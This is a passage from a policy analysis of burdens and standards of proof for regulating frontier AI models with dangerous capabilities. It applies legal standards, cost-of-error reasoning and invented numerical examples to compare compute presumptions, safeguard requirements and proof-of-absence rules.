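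Accusations of dishonesty may call for a different burden. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's own conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the other party bears the burden. This applies to whether a developer hid a bad result, but less to whether its model can help make a virus, which is mainly a question about the model. A regulator could therefore require the developer to produce its capability tests, but take on the burden of proving that the developer had concealed one. This would work only if inspectors had enough access to find the concealed test.

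A regulator with few staff could investigate a random sample of submissions in depth. Suppose hiding a bad result saves a developer €20 million, and inspectors examine one submission in ten and always find what is hidden. The fine must then exceed €200 million to make concealment unprofitable. With fines limited to 3% of turnover, the EU could impose such a fine only on a company with turnover above about €6.7 billion. Inspectors would have to check smaller developers more often.

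## How strong the evidence should be, given the cost of each error

Whoever produces the evidence, the strength a regulator should require before restricting a model depends on how much damage it would do to restrict a safe model or leave a dangerous one unrestricted. Most people will carry an umbrella if there is a slight chance of rain, but they need a much worse forecast to cancel a wedding.

### Where to draw the line

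Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. (M is a cost here and has nothing to do with Model M.) Leaving the model unrestricted has an expected cost of p × M, because it is a mistake only if the capability exists. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Restriction is therefore cheaper when

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so knowing that the stakes are high isn't enough to set the threshold. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) makes this point about criminal trials. High stakes make it worse to convict an innocent person, but also worse to acquit a guilty one.

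The cost of a miss is an average over possible outcomes, so the worst outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. Suppose a pandemic would cost $21 trillion, and releasing a model with the capability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. The expected harm is $2.1 billion. If the model would also bring $100 million in benefits, the net cost of a miss is $2 billion. A false alarm loses only the $100 million in benefits, so a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

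Nobody can measure that 1 in 10,000 chance, and the result depends heavily on it. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to $210 million and the line rises from 4.8% to 48%. Two regulators who agree about every test result could still draw lines ten times apart, but they would know that their disagreement is about this chance.

How strong the evidence should be is partly a political choice. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and self-certifying companies should not decide what failure rate society accepts from high-risk AI systems, and that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided it. Aviation has such a figure, one in a billion, which experts reached by consensus. Reaching one for AI the same way would be harder because many of its uses have no accident record.

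### A success rate is not a probability of danger

Model M's 60 independent failures put an upper bound of 4.9% on its success rate per attempt. This bound can't be compared with the 4.8% line, because the line applies to p, the probability that Model M has the capability at all. If everyone knew that a model succeeded in 4% of attempts, and that rate was high enough to count as dangerous, p would be 100%.

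To calculate p from the test results, the regulator needs a starting estimate of p. If a dangerous model would succeed in 5% of attempts, 60 independent failures put Model M below the line only if the starting estimate was below about 52%. That limit falls to about 11% if the testers ran six tasks ten times each, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier. It falls to about 8% if the attempts were independent but a dangerous model would succeed in only 1% of them.

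Kaplow thinks it would be harmful to leave out the starting estimate when deciding what somebody may do in future. He compares this to a doctor interpreting a test, who has to consider how common the disease is. Officials may be uneasy about deciding a case on an estimate that is partly opinion, but a regulator that looks only at the test results is in effect using a starting estimate of 50%, which is also an opinion.

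### The standards that courts use

Substantial evidence is the weakest of the four main American standards. Courts use it mostly to review government agencies' findings. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court defined it as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". An appeals court opinion on FindLaw describes it as more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance.

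The default standard of proof in civil cases is preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Courts require stronger evidence if a statute or the Constitution does, or in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking their citizenship. In *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives seeking overtime from a food distributor argued that the company should have to meet a higher standard, partly because it controlled much of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this and confirmed the default. If Congress passed an AI law that didn't mention a standard, courts would probably apply preponderance too, even though developers control most of the evidence.

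Clear and convincing evidence is the standard for ending someone's parental rights and, in many states, for proving fraud. California's SB 53 applies it to AI developers accused of punishing whistleblowers. Prosecutors must meet a higher standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports the percentages that 124 judges, mostly from state trial courts, assigned to such standards. The last column applies the cost formula in reverse to show how bad a false alarm would have to be, compared with a miss, to justify each average.

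| Standard | Typical use | Judges' average | Implied cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 42% | 0.7 |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% | 1 |
| Preponderance | Most civil cases | 54% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing | Ending parental rights | 73% | 2.8 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 9 |

Even the average for a brief police stop is far above 4.8%. A regulator that had to show that a model probably had the capability would therefore ignore most of the risks worth acting on under the formula. A legislature could fix this by instead requiring the regulator to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that there is at least a 5% chance that the model has the capability, much as the Benzene plurality asked whether a significant risk was more likely than not.

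### Why courts avoid percentages

Courts have mostly refused to attach numbers to these standards. The Supreme Court has said that nobody can reduce probable cause to a percentage. In a 2004 robbery case in Washington, DC, the only witness rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The appeals court overturned the guilty finding, partly because an earlier survey suggested that judges wanted more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called quantifying reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold".

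He had a point, since a witness's confidence is not the probability that she is right. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe also warned in 1971 that mathematics at a trial could overwhelm the other evidence. But *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews experiments in which stricter standards reduced plaintiffs' wins, as intended, when the definitions included probabilities but not when they were purely verbal.

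An AI regulator has better reasons than a jury to use a numerical standard of proof, because it will judge many models and should treat them consistently, and because it can check its earlier estimates as tests improve. The EU instead requires that a developer's arguments "manifestly" call a presumption into question, which leaves officials no numerical estimate to check later.

### What the agency must believe and what a court will check

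An agency and the court that reviews its decision apply different standards to the evidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred a fund manager from associating with any investment adviser after finding that he had broken antifraud rules. He argued that such a severe penalty required clear and convincing evidence. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen the lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for formal agency hearings of this kind. A court reviewing the agency's decision asks only whether substantial evidence supports it, and does not reweigh the evidence.

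Suppose an AI agency used such a hearing, concluded that a model was 60% likely to pose a significant risk, and restricted it. A judge who would have said 40% should still uphold the restriction if a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion. But if the agency's own estimate was 40%, it should not have restricted the model, even if a court would have upheld the decision. Officials who ask only whether a judge would overrule them are using too low a standard.

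*Biestek* shows how little a court may require. A former carpenter applied for disability benefits, and a labour expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench-assembly jobs and 120,000 sorting jobs he could do. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The Court ruled six to three that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony. AI evaluators have a better reason for secrecy, because publishing a prompt that produces a working virus protocol would be dangerous. But benefits hearings are unusually informal, and the Court accepted that withholding data could sometimes make testimony too weak to support a decision.

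### Who should bear the risk of error

The Supreme Court explained the purpose of these standards in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted he was mentally ill but denied he was dangerous, and two psychiatrists disagreed. His lawyers wanted the state to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, but the Texas Supreme Court ruled that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

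In Addington v. Texas, a case about committing a man to a psychiatric hospital against his will, the US Supreme Court said that a standard of proof serves "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". The two sides share that risk about equally under a preponderance of the evidence, while society takes nearly all of it in a criminal trial. The Court thought it unfair to make Addington bear half the risk when he could lose his freedom. But it also rejected the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet it, and people who needed treatment would go without. It settled on clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the two.

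Two of the Court's reasons apply well to AI. The first is that a psychiatrist predicting danger has to interpret the facts, as does a virologist reading a model's answers, whereas a jury in a robbery trial decides whether a specific event happened. If the standard is so high that experts can never meet it, the side with the burden of proof always loses. The second reason is that doctors and relatives would keep watching the patient and could get a mistake corrected, so the Court tolerated more risk of error. The argument for protecting the individual applies less well, because a company that has to delay a product loses much less than a man locked in a hospital.

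### How a standard changes what developers build

Kaplow argues that much of a standard of proof's effect comes from people changing their behaviour in anticipation of it. The cost formula and *Addington* leave this out because they start with a case that has already reached the decision-maker. A lower standard deters more harmful conduct, but it also discourages (or "chills") useful conduct that officials might mistake for harmful. He thinks the best standard balances these effects, and that a preponderance of the evidence does so only by coincidence.

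His analysis of decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, is close to the formula above. But he notes that drug companies do their research before they seek approval, so the approval standard affects which drugs they try to develop. AI developers also spend most of their money before anyone can test the finished model.

Suppose a model will earn $60 million if its developer can release it. Under a high standard of proof, the regulator blocks 10% of dangerous models and no harmless ones. Under a lower standard, it blocks 50% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. The developer could spend $10 million to make a dangerous model harmless by removing virology from its training data. Under the high standard, removing the data raises expected revenue by $6 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't do it. Under the lower standard, it raises expected revenue by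 $24 million, so the developer does.

Suppose another company wants to spend $55 million on a harmless model for designing vaccines, which would also earn $60 million. Under the high standard, it expects a $5 million profit. Under the lower one, its expected revenue is only $54 million, so it expects to lose $1 million and abandons the project. The regulator will never record this as a false alarm, because nobody built the model. Counting only the models that regulators judge therefore misses some of the benefit and some of the harm of a low standard.

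The same applies when a company judges its own models. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* includes product launches among the private decisions that need a standard of proof. If a company's safety team often blocks releases on weak evidence, its researchers will probably avoid biology, including useful work.

Kaplow also sees a case for a very high standard where a government might use the law against its opponents. Critics had a similar worry about the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Kaplow points out that it is hard to know beforehand which cases need this protection, and that giving it to everyone has serious drawbacks. For AI, requiring officials to give written reasons that a court can review quickly would be a protection with fewer drawbacks.

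### What changes the cost of each error

Mistakes cost less when people can undo them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore says assessors should consider whether anyone could detect an error and reverse its consequences. Suppose harm from a hosted model builds up evenly over three years, but officials notice after a month and have the model withdrawn. The net cost of a miss then falls from $2 billion to about $56 million, and the line rises from 4.8% to 64%. These assumptions fit fraud, but not a pandemic that begins without warning. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model, so the line stays at 4.8%.

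A regulator can also lift a restriction that turns out to be a mistake. A month's delay does far less harm than a permanent ban, but a month is still a large part of the time before a better model appears, and lifting the restriction can't help a patient who died waiting for a treatment. The developer's lost revenue overstates the loss to society if its customers can switch to a competitor.

If an equally capable model is already available, restricting a new one prevents little harm, because attackers can use the existing one. Anthropic made this argument when it compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. But ordinary users can switch too, so the benefits lost are also small, and the ratio of harm prevented to benefits lost may hardly change. The argument is strongest when the existing model has open weights and the new one is much cheaper or more useful for legitimate work. It is weaker when both models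 are hosted, because a regulator could restrict both.

### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the same problem. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

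In its strongest form, the argument for reversing the burden of proof is that we can learn from most mistakes but not from one that kills millions of people. If only the disaster itself would prove the danger, a regulator that waits for proof has chosen to accept the disaster. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and cites Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who dissented in 1995 when the Court refused to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when an activity might cause irreversible damage, because the party creating the danger may hold most of the information.

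*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that AI developers should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. This demand is reasonable, but developers often don't understand the threat, and giving them the burden of proof won't produce knowledge that nobody has. The paper also cites a more modest precedent. The World Trade Organization's appeals body said that a government could rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it came from qualified and respected sources. That standard would let a regulator act before experts agree, but wouldn't require it to act on every fear.

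The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because both action and inaction carry risks. Blocking a model that is good at biology may delay a vaccine, and blocking one that is good at hacking may leave hospitals with software flaws it would have found. A regulator that had to avoid every serious risk could therefore neither allow the release nor forbid it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

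Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that they only mean catastrophic and irreversible harm, which delaying a useful product rarely causes. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, as long as people consider what the precautions cost. This reply is fairly convincing, except when the same model might help stop a pandemic, because then blocking it could also lead to catastrophe. Regulators therefore have to count the cost of a false alarm. If they set it to zero, the acceptable probability of danger is also zero, and no developer can ever produce enough evidence of safety.

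### Matching the evidence to the duty

So far the regulator has had to choose between restricting a model and leaving it alone. If it also has milder options, it can use a sliding standard, which requires stronger evidence for heavier duties. Criminal law works this way. A police officer needs less evidence to stop someone in the street than to arrest them, and a jury needs much more to convict.

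The table splits the earlier example, with its $100 million false alarm and $2 billion miss, into three steps, and the division of costs among them is invented. Each line gives the probability of danger at which a step becomes worthwhile once the regulator has taken the earlier ones.

| Step | Extra cost if the model is harmless | Extra harm avoided if it is dangerous | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require reports and thorough tests | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |
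| Require safeguards on a hosted model | $10 million | $800 million | 1.2% |
| Block release | $88 million | $800 million | 9.9% |

A regulator that can only block release should do so when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 4.8%. If it can also impose milder duties, it should block only above 9.9%, because safeguards already prevent much of the harm. Milder duties therefore spare developers some mistaken bans, and they also protect the public from models that a regulator limited to blocking would have allowed. The middle step, requiring safeguards, doesn't work for open weights because users can remove them, so the threshold for blocking publication falls to 5.8%. A developer could sell access to a model with a 7% chance of being dangerous if it used filters, but could not publish the weights.

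The sliding standard also lets officials make some decisions without settling every disagreement. Starting from 50%, the chance that Model M is dangerous after 60 failures was about 4%, 29% or 35%, depending on the assumptions. Any of these figures justifies tests and safeguards, so officials can require both without deciding which assumptions are right. They need to decide that only when considering whether to block release. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends checking whether the possibilities would lead to different decisions, and says that if they would, an assessor cannot settle the matter by picking the most convenient one.

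Weak evidence is a particularly good reason to require tests, because tests can make it stronger. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for policies that seek such evidence, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to meet them. A regulator could also delay a release for 30 days if there is a credible sign of danger. The delay would end automatically unless the regulator could by then meet the higher standard for blocking the release.

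Developers may fear that officials will keep adding light duties until the combined cost matches that of a ban. The regulator should therefore count the total cost of the duties it imposes, including those already in force. The law should also state clearly what evidence triggers each step. In the survey of judges, the answers for reasonable suspicion had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 for a preponderance. If AI regulators disagreed that much about when to require a test, a developer's duties would depend largely on which official handled its case.

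## The four rules applied to the same hundred models

A legislature has to choose a rule before it knows which models companies will build. One way to compare the four rules is to apply them to the same set of models and count the mistakes. The example below is invented, and nobody knows the real figures.

Suppose developers build 100 models, ten of which could help a novice make a biological weapon. Every model takes the same tests. Eight of the ten capable models and 30 of the 90 harmless ones exceed a compute threshold. Within each group, a model's compute is unrelated to its test result.

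| Models | Clear positive | Inconclusive | Clear negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with the capability | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 90 without it | 1 | 39 | 50 |

### What each rule gets wrong

If regulators must prove danger, they can restrict only the six models with clear positive results, one of which is a false positive. Five capable models remain unrestricted, four because their test results were inconclusive and one because of a false negative.

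If developers must prove that a model lacks the capability, only models with clear negative results avoid restrictions. This rule misses one dangerous model and restricts 40 harmless ones, nearly all because their results were inconclusive.

The compute presumption in this example is stricter than the EU's. It keeps a model above the threshold off the market unless its tests are clearly negative, and allows a model below the threshold unless its tests are clearly positive. On average, the rule misses 1.8 capable models, of which 0.8 are above the threshold and test clearly negative, and 1 is below it and does not test clearly positive. The rule also produces 14 false alarms.

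A rule that requires safeguards unless a capability can be ruled out affects the same models as a rule that requires proof of absence, but restricts them less. Suppose putting safeguards on a harmless model does a fifth as much damage as blocking it, and safeguards stop 80% of the harm from a capable model. The 40 false alarms then do as much damage as blocking eight harmless models. Nine capable models are on the market with safeguards, and together they do as much harm as 1.8 capable models without safeguards. One more capable model is on the market with no safeguards.

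Let R be the number of false alarms that would do as much damage as one miss. Kaplow notes that an examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. Similarly, the larger R is, the surer an evaluator should be of a model before clearing it.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Cheapest of the four when R is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
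| Regulators prove danger | 5 | 1 | 5R + 1 | below 3.2 |
| Safeguards unless ruled out | 1, plus 9 with safeguards | 40, at a fifth of the cost | 2.8R + 8 | 3.2 to 6 |
| Compute presumption | 1.8 | 14 | 1.8R + 14 | 6 to 32.5 |
| Developers prove absence | 1 | 40 | R + 40 | above 32.5 |

If a miss costs $2 billion and a false alarm costs $100 million, as before, R is 20. The compute presumption then costs 50, compared with 60 for proof of absence, 64 for safeguards and 101 if regulators must prove danger.

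The last crossing point is between the compute presumption and proof of absence, which differ only in how they treat models below the threshold with inconclusive tests. On average, that group contains 26 harmless models and 0.8 capable ones, so blocking them all is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 32.5 times as bad as a false alarm (26 ÷ 0.8).

Doctors use a similar method to decide whether a test is worth using. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare using a test with treating everybody and treating nobody. In their hypothetical study, 10% of the men have high-grade prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Using a prediction model to decide which men to biopsy is better than biopsying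 all of them, except for doctors so worried about cancer that they would order a biopsy at a risk below 2 or 3%.

Similarly, blocking all hundred models gives a loss of 90, which is less than the loss from requiring proof of absence once R exceeds 50. At that point a regulator would block any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. The tests clear one capable model for every 50 harmless ones, so about 2% of the models they clear are capable. A regulator with R above 50 should therefore block even the models these tests clear.

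### The same models with weaker tests

Now suppose the testers make less effort to draw out the models' abilities. The ten capable models give two clear positives, five inconclusive results and three clear negatives. The harmless models' results don't change, so the number of false alarms stays the same.

| Rule | Total cost | Cheapest of the four when R is |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators prove danger | 8R + 1 | below 1.9 |
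| Safeguards unless ruled out | 4.4R + 8 | 1.9 to 15 |
| Compute presumption | 4R + 14 | 15 to 26 |
| Developers prove absence | 3R + 40 | above 26 |

Requiring regulators to prove danger now causes three more misses. The safeguards rule adds fewer because it treats clear positives and inconclusive results alike, so only the two additional clear negatives matter. Each adds 0.8 of a miss because safeguards would have stopped 80% of the harm. The point where safeguards become the better choice therefore falls from 3.2 to 1.9.

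The compute presumption's results worsen more than the safeguards rule's. Both rules leave all three wrongly cleared models unrestricted, but below the threshold the presumption also leaves unrestricted the capable models that no longer give a clear positive. It now produces only 0.4 fewer misses than the safeguards rule, down from one, and still produces six more false alarms. A miss therefore has to be 15 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of six times, before the presumption is the better rule.

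The last crossing point falls from 32.5 to 26 because the inconclusive group below the threshold now contains one capable model on average, up from 0.8. Proof of absence therefore has the lowest loss of the four rules over a wider range of R, even though its own loss at an R of 30 rises from 70 to 130. Blocking every model would still produce a loss of only 90.

A regulator could also ignore these weak tests and require safeguards on all 100 models. The total loss would then be 2R + 18, which is lower than under any of the four rules once R exceeds about 4.2. When three in ten capable models get a clear negative, using the tests is worse than ignoring them unless a miss does fairly little harm.

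### Which assumptions matter most

The ranking depends heavily on how much of the harm safeguards stop. With the original tests, the safeguards rule never ranks first if they stop less than about 75%, and the compute presumption never ranks first if they stop more than about 89%. The assumed 80% falls in the narrow band between these figures, where each of the four rules ranks first over some range. For open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, the real figure may be close to zero.

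The example also gives the rules different remedies, which makes the compute presumption look better than it should. The safeguards rule lets developers release even models that clearly have the capability. If regulators blocked those models and required safeguards only for inconclusive results, the cost would be 1.8R + 8.8, which is lower than the compute presumption's at every value of R. The presumption therefore has the lowest cost for R between 6 and 32.5 only because the example's safeguards rule is unusually lenient towards clear positives.

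Dangerous models may also be much rarer than one in ten. If only one model in 100 had the capability and the tests were equally accurate, every crossing point would be 11 times as high. Requiring regulators to prove danger would be the best rule until R reached 35, and requiring proof of absence would be best only above about 358. People may disagree about the burden of proof only because they have different guesses about how common dangerous models are.

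How well compute predicts capability matters less than one might expect, as long as it has some predictive value. In the example, capable models are 2.4 times as likely as harmless ones to exceed the threshold. If a third of each group exceeded it, compute would not help identify capable models, and the presumption would produce a loss of about 3.7R + 14, more than the safeguards rule at any value of R. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that compute has limited power to predict risk, so this possibility is a concern.

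Better tests would do more to settle the argument than a better threshold. If only ten of the harmless models had inconclusive results, instead of 39, proof of absence would be the rule with the smallest total loss above an R of 8.3. Developers' objection that they can't prove a negative would also be much weaker if tests could clear most harmless models.

The example leaves out the cost of testing. It also assumes that developers build the same hundred models under every rule but, as Kaplow argues, a standard of proof also affects what people choose to build.

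### A combined design

These results suggest combining parts of the four rules. High training compute would trigger a duty to test, and the test result would determine who bears the burden of persuasion. The regulator would need stronger evidence to impose heavier duties, and a negative finding would expire.

The first step uses compute only as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They read the EU's AI Act similarly, with capability levels in the code of practice determining how strict the safeguards should be once a model exceeds the compute threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute thresholds and capability thresholds are not substitutes.

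The trigger needs regular revision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses training compute as its example of a measure that became outdated. Officials should also be able to order tests of a small model if they have a specific reason to suspect it. Ansari finds that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches duties to inference, so a large increase in the compute a model uses to answer questions should trigger new tests too.

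If the tests clearly showed the capability, the developer would have to persuade the regulator that release was safe. If the result was inconclusive, safeguards would be required until the developer ruled the capability out. If the result was clearly negative, the regulator would have to prove danger before restricting the model. An inadequate test would count as inconclusive, so a developer couldn't avoid safeguards by running a weak one. Model M's compute is above the EU threshold, so its developer would have to test it. If its sixty failures came from only six tasks, the regulator could reasonably call the result inconclusive and require safeguards.

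The EU's code of practice already contains a version of the expiry rule. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must explain why a model's risk is acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gets new tools or more inference compute, or if testing methods improve materially. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed. That exception is too generous, because attackers may find better ways to use an unchanged model before anyone updates the official tests. A June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have required audits of large developers twice a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

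The bill that grew out of that draft, the FRONTIER Act, resembles part of the combined design. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it requires all frontier developers to publish reports on new models, and very large developers must also have a licensed outside organisation assess their safety practices. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This is a cost comparison like the one above, but two assessors could apply it with very different values of R.

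On the hundred models, the combined design would have a loss of 2.44R + 3.6, assuming someone still tests the models below the threshold and the regulator blocks every clear positive. This is less than the loss under any of the original four rules for R between about 1 and 16. If nobody tests the smaller models, the loss rises to about 3.4R + 2.9, and the range shrinks to between 1.2 and 6.7. With weak tests of all the models, the loss would be 4.8R + 3.6, because misses would roughly double.

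### What each side would object to

People who want regulators to prove danger first would object to an inconclusive test being enough to impose safeguards. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) wants decisions to rest on specific risks rather than "broad concerns about perceived capacity or computing power". He expects a vetting agency to favour some companies and punish others for political reasons. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that certification gives at most a false sense of security.

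In the example, requiring safeguards on inconclusive models above the threshold is worthwhile once a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, a miss has to be about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The objection is therefore much stronger for someone who thinks dangerous models are rare. Changing these numbers would not resolve the separate worry about politics. The combined design could include Londoño's remedies, which are public reasons and a chance to appeal.

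Those who want proof of absence would say that the design lets developers release models nobody has shown to be safe. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants a mandatory review of whether each frontier model is safe to release, and would block any model that fails. He criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring that judgement before release. The combined design does require it, but a yes-or-no judgement poorly suits the 43 of the hundred models whose tests are inconclusive. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, likewise warn that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly. Sexton might still like the expiry rule, since he wants decisions to be time-bound and reversible.

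Supporters of the compute presumption would object that a large model can reach the market after an inconclusive test. They would be right if a miss were more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, because the harm that gets past the safeguards would then outweigh the harm of blocking harmless models. Safeguards do little for open weights, so blocking the same group is worthwhile there if a miss is more than about 4 times as bad. The design should therefore be stricter about publishing weights than about selling access.

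The last objection is that small models with inconclusive tests would need no safeguards. Those who want safeguards whenever a capability can't be ruled out would extend them to these models. In the example, that is worthwhile once R exceeds about 8, which is plausible for a biological weapon, and this gap is probably the design's weakest point. But extending safeguards means someone has to pay to test the 62 models below the threshold.
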